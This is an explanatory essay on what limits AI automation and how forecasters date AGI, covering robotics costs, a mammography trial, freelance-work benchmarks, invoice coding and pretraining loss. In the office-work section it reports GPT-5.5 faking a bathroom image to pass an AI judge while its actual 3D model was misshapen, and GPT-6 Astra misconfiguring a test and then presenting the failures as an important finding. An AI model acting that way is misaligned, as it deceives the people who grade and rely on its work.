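The car would still have 70 per cent fewer crashes overall, but it would be dangerous in one situation that regulators can easily see. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average isn't enough to tell whether a car is ready for a particular road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of those miles were driven by an older version. Remote staff also help when a car gets stuck.

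Roadworks support Kapoor and Narayanan's point about learning from use, because each closure is laid out differently and Waymo can't repeatedly send a car into the same live closure to see what works.

For most other robots, price is a larger obstacle than any of the five explanations. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human workers on cost in only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

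### A screening trial that took nearly five years

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine every screening mammogram. A trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this procedure or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most examinations then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

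The AI-supported readings caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent for readings by two radiologists, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, though that difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that the AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its last in December 2022. The researchers then waited about two years for any missed cancers to appear, and published the full results a year later. The AI could already read mammograms when the trial began, and the records already existed, because hospitals keep old mammograms and know which patients later developed cancer. Most of the delay came from checking how well the AI worked, and a faster computer wouldn't have made missed cancers appear sooner.

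Developers can test new software on stored images in an afternoon, so image-reading AI improved without waiting for trials like this one. But tests on stored images can't show how a radiologist will react to the software's marks, or what she will overlook when it marks nothing. The long trial therefore delayed confident use of AI in clinics much more than it delayed progress in the technology, and the software it tested was years old by the time the favourable result came out.

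### Office work

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare each AI's result with what a paid professional delivered.

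When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of the projects (six). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent (about 38) by July 2026. Projects that take people longer weren't harder for the models. Current systems finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

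OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional in 71 per cent of comparisons on GDPval, its test of tasks from 44 occupations. The same model scored 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require 3D models or video. Either result alone could mislead readers about how much office work AI can do.

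Neither test involves a regulator or a reluctant manager, so slow organisations can't explain the failures, but a lack of automatic checking might. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, and then tried it on newer ones. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 15. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and models are still poor at operating such software. If a developer used this judge as a grader in RL, the model would learn to produce more fakes of this kind. Automatic checking is limited partly by what models can do, so a model that learned to use design software could get better at both doing the work and judging it.

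Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had handed it in. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In Hong's November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, both of these newer models also fell short of the standard for employees.

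Epoch AI's experience comes close to testing Patel's view of slow adoption, because the organisation is small, knows the models well and is keen to use them. It gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart. Missing records and slow management don't explain that result, so the model's ability is the most likely limit. Hong and colleagues also dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make them in one try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step, so adoption followed ability almost immediately in this case, though a single organisation can't prove much.

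Larger surveys measure how many firms use AI rather than how much they gain from it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and about 5 per cent in Romania. Firms in both countries can buy the same models, so the models' ability alone can't explain the eightfold difference. Differences in firm size, industry, language, wages and management might help explain it. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found less change in US workplaces than the AI industry has advertised. Counting users also misses changes in what firms buy from outside. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for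 freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

### An invoice that leaves out the answer

When a company receives an invoice, a clerk has to enter it in the accounts under the right codes. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), which grew out of its author's consulting work on accounting software, argues that this task is more like driving a car than reading text from a scan, because the inputs vary, the rules change and mistakes cost money. Above all, most of what the clerk must enter isn't on the invoice.

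Suppose a plumber bills a property manager $6,000 for a new boiler at 14 Elm Street.

| What the clerk enters | Is it on the invoice? | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Date and total | Yes | The invoice |
| Vendor code | No | The firm's vendor list, where the plumber may appear twice |
| Property code | Only the address | The firm's property list |
| Ledger account | No | The firm's rule on when a repair counts as an asset |
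| Split between owners | No | A contract, or an old email |

A general model can read the first row and knows from pretraining how companies usually treat a boiler. It can't know this firm's codes, because the firm has never published them. Even a good system will make frequent mistakes if it has to predict several fields. If it gets each of the last four right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole invoice right with probability

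0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Nearly one invoice in five would contain an error. *Depth Over Breadth* recommends that the software handle routine invoices and send a clerk any invoice with a low-confidence field. The clerk's corrections then become training data.

The boiler example doesn't fully support the conclusion of *Depth Over Breadth* that the advantage in AI now belongs to people with deep knowledge of a field. An accountant with thirty years' experience who joined the firm this morning wouldn't know the property code either. She would look at how somebody coded the last boiler, and ask a colleague if that didn't help. Most of what the model lacks is the knowledge of local circumstances that Hayek described, so it needs access to the firm's files more than lessons from an expert. If so, this gap will slow the spread of AI from firm to firm but do little to slow improvement in the best models.

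The files can mislead, however, because different clerks code similar invoices differently and rarely record why. If a firm's clerks recorded 70 of 100 near-identical boilers as assets and 30 as repairs, when all 100 should have been assets, a system that always chose the correct code would match the records only 70 per cent of the time. A manager might well blame the model for that score when the errors were in the records.

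### Telling the explanations apart

The cases are hard to compare because the advantages tend to come together.

| Work | Records | Automatic check | Who must allow or adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Published proofs | Proof checker | Almost nobody |
| Physics calculations | Published papers | Numerical answer | Almost nobody |
| Software | Public code | Tests, with gaps | Programmers |
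| Driving | The company's own miles | Crashes, which are rare | Regulators and passengers |
| Breast screening | Stored images and later diagnoses | Years of follow-up | Hospitals and regulators |
| Freelance projects | Finished work without the reasoning | None that is reliable | Clients |
| Invoice coding | Private files | Past entries, which conflict | The firm and its auditors |

Mathematics, physics calculations and software all have good records, results that are easy to check and little regulation, so we can't tell from them which factor matters most. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help. The factors also affect one another. A hospital that distrusts a tool won't share its records, and without them the tool stays weak, which justifies the distrust.

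In a small test, Chandra and colleagues reran every physics problem without web access and changed nothing else. GPT-6 Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46, so it hardly needed to look anything up. It had evidently memorised much of the literature, which means the experiment doesn't show how it would do in a field with no literature to memorise.

Invoice coding would allow a sharper test. A firm could have two senior accountants agree on the correct codes for 1,000 new invoices, then have the same model code them twice, once without and once with the firm's past entries, contracts and emails. If these records raised accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent, the model had lacked information it needed. If accuracy stayed at 60, the model was unable to use the records. If the model reached 95 per cent but clerks were still coding every invoice a year later, the obstacle would be the firm or its auditors.

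The effect of automatic checking is best studied within one profession, where records and regulation are much the same for every task. In accounting, a developer could train one model on equal amounts of practice in bank reconciliations, which a program can check, and memos to the partners, which it can't. If the two tasks were about equally hard to begin with, much faster improvement at reconciliations would suggest that automatic checking made the difference.

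Comparing places with different rules helps show how much regulation limits use. If Waymo's cars returned to freeways in Texas and handled roadworks there without trouble, while California's ban remained, the ban would be the main reason they were still off California's freeways. So far Waymo has stayed off freeways in both states.

The release of a better model is also a natural experiment, because it immediately changes what AI can do but leaves a firm's managers, files and legal duties unchanged. Epoch AI started using a model to make its basic charts soon after one could do so. If thousands of firms handed over work that quickly after each new release, Patel would be right that the models' ability had been holding them back. If usage hardly changed for years after models had passed a test like Epoch AI's, Kapoor and Narayanan would have the better explanation.

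## What forecasters conclude

Nobody has compared thousands of firms in this way yet, but forecasters already publish dates for when AI will match human experts. Each date depends on a view about bottlenecks, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

### Turning bottlenecks into dates

Suppose AI systems take over AI research in the middle of 2027. AI then still needs as much progress as ten years of research used to bring before it matches the best experts in every field. It gets there at

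date = mid-2027 + (10 years / speed-up) + waiting time

The speed-up is how much faster research goes once AI does it. The waiting time is the time that faster research can't shorten, such as months spent recording how people work in hospitals.

| Speed-up | Waiting time | AI matches experts in every field |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | None | Start of 2028 |
| 20 times | 3 years | Start of 2031 |
| 3 times | None | Late 2030 |
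| None | None | Mid-2037 |
| None | 3 years | Mid-2040 |

These numbers are only illustrative, though the factor of 20 matches Ege Erdil's rough description of an intelligence explosion as ten years of progress in six months. Two people who agree about when AI will take over AI research can disagree by more than twelve years about the timing of everything else.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give the second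 milestone a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is 80 per cent throughout that range, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times.

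The group hadn't expected this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of its forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4 per cent. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's runs that agreed with the METR figure, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

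How far a surprising estimate should move a forecast depends on how often such estimates are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives the speed-up a 4 per cent chance, and METR would report it 80 per cent of the time if it were real. If METR would also report it 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't real, the forecaster should now believe in it with probability

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 per cent

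With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the answer is 77 per cent. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure treats the estimate as certain. Lifland and colleagues don't rely on that result alone, but several of their other methods also use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect them too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) includes an AI-redrawn version of METR's graph of Anthropic's progress, from which dprkay suspects a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a milder acceleration. A line with such a jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards also fits the data quite well.

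The forecast for all fields also assumes that AI will master other fields soon after it masters research. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a 50 per cent chance of AI that beats experts in every field by then. These figures imply that if the researcher arrives by the deadline, there is about a 71 per cent chance that the broader AI will too. The researcher might not arrive until autumn, which would leave only months for AI to master medicine, law and management.

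Kokotajlo defended this assumption in the November debate that Patel hosted. He expects limits such as AI's need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates, leaving systems that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Forethought makes the same argument about learning algorithms, but Kokotajlo expects the change to take less than the year Forethought allowed. The group's simple extrapolations follow research judgement, productivity and automation at AI companies, and none includes a delay for acquiring knowledge from other fields.

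### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's main reason is that an explosion would have to run on a fixed pool of chips and, apart from synthetic data, a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use them, and the loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before it stopped. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make such a long run likely, though he doesn't claim to know that the loop would stop early. His view is reasonable given how uncertain the estimates of r and σ are.

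The gap between the two men is smaller than their dates suggest. Evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise Erdil's probability from 20 per cent (odds of one to four) to 50 per cent (even odds). In the debate, both agreed that the difference in probability wasn't huge and that society needed a plan in either case.

Doubt about an explosion explains why Erdil doesn't expect full automation by 2028, but not why his median is as late as 2040. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a transcript of a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, contains an older argument that may help explain the later date. It argues that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. On that view, very smart AI systems are only one of many changes needed. This is a good argument about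 the economy, but a weaker one about when AI could do the work.

Erdil nevertheless expects a lot of progress soon. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What Patel changed his mind about

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast more than either of them. In mid-2025 he gave AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

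Patel hasn't raised his estimate of how well current models learn. In his reply to critics eleven days later, he still called them worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he no longer thinks that the inability to learn on the job stops AI from automating AI research. His original dilemma treated that inability as a sign that human-level AI was far away. He now thinks that models with this flaw could invent successors without it.

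Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He points out that GPT-6 is still uneven but does almost everything far better than GPT-3, so narrow progress in research could bring broad gains. This is a fair reading, but between those two models developers also paid for huge numbers of expert examples and practice tasks. To repeat the gain in a year, automated researchers would have to get this material much faster or learn to do without it.

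AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI's system had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research hardly needs these abilities. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true, AI developers mostly want a method that works.

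He gives the transformer as an example. Many researchers had identified attention, the mechanism at the centre of the design, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that patiently combined known ideas might find many such inventions.

The analogy is weaker when each test takes a lot of computing time. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. A system that can check a thousand proofs has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If a proper test of a training method takes 100 hours on a GPU, 3,000 hours is enough for 30 tests, and the chance falls to 3 per cent. Epoch AI's experiment with SDPO was closer to real AI research than proving theorems is, and the models in that experiment fell short of the human technique.

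Progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI will soon do the parts of AI research where it can easily score the results. It doesn't support the same conclusion about every other field, since models became excellent at mathematics without becoming reliable at bookkeeping.

### What falling loss can show

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, says the hard part is defining a measure worth improving, which requires data and environments. Patel replies that AI research already has such a measure in pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts unseen text.

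Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability p that it assigned to the fourth. After doing this for every token in the test, the tester computes

loss = average of −ln(p)

This is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarises Jakub Pachocki's article.

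| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The rate that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026 was about seven times the earlier one. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months instead of nearly three years. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed work, the fast rate should end when OpenAI has caught up.

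The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a line of code is 20. If the line is divided into 25 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.8. If it is divided into 20 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, although the model predicts the line equally well. An uncorrected change like this after GPT-4 would hide some early progress and make the later acceleration look sharper. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test uses little data.

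Even an accurate curve might be weak evidence about other fields, because the test text is OpenAI's own code. A developer that put more code into its training data could lower this loss without improving the model's understanding of contracts. Patel and Han avoided this problem in their study of training data by giving the models ten sets of questions, because they couldn't fairly compare loss across models trained on different text. Average loss can also fall because a model predicts brackets and variable names more confidently, while it still misses the few tokens that record a difficult decision.

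Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

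Gains from RL may be less general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on a test called WeirdML V2 did not accelerate around the time developers began to use RL more heavily, although progress on other measures did. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent RL hasn't focused on.

Pachocki's claim that better prediction brings broader intelligence is reasonable, since a model that predicted code well began producing major results in mathematics. But mathematics is similar to code and just as easy to check, so measuring how well the same models predict unpublished contracts, clinical notes and accounts would be a better test of whether the gains are general.

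### How much weight the dates deserve

Forecasters have recently been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments that by August 2025 AI might complete tasks that take people eight hours about half the time. Progress was only about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. But in June 2026 METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours at that success rate, so the fast forecast was less than a year too early.

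The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved back and forth. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding alone was late 2029, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. The sharp revision came three months later. The 2008 predictions are a longer-running example of experts being right about some things and badly wrong about others.

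Other prominent forecasts also give short timelines. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AGI is two to three years away. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Patel as saying that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's study of Anthropic, and Hassabis runs a company that builds AI.

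The dates for automated AI research deserve some weight, because forecasters can check them every few months against measurements from inside AI companies. The dates for other fields deserve much less, because there is no record of automated researchers turning their discoveries into expertise in medicine or management. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so his forecast will be tested within about a year. If AI research is largely automated by then but models still need purpose-built practice for each profession, he will have been right about the research and wrong about how quickly it overcomes the need for domain knowledge.
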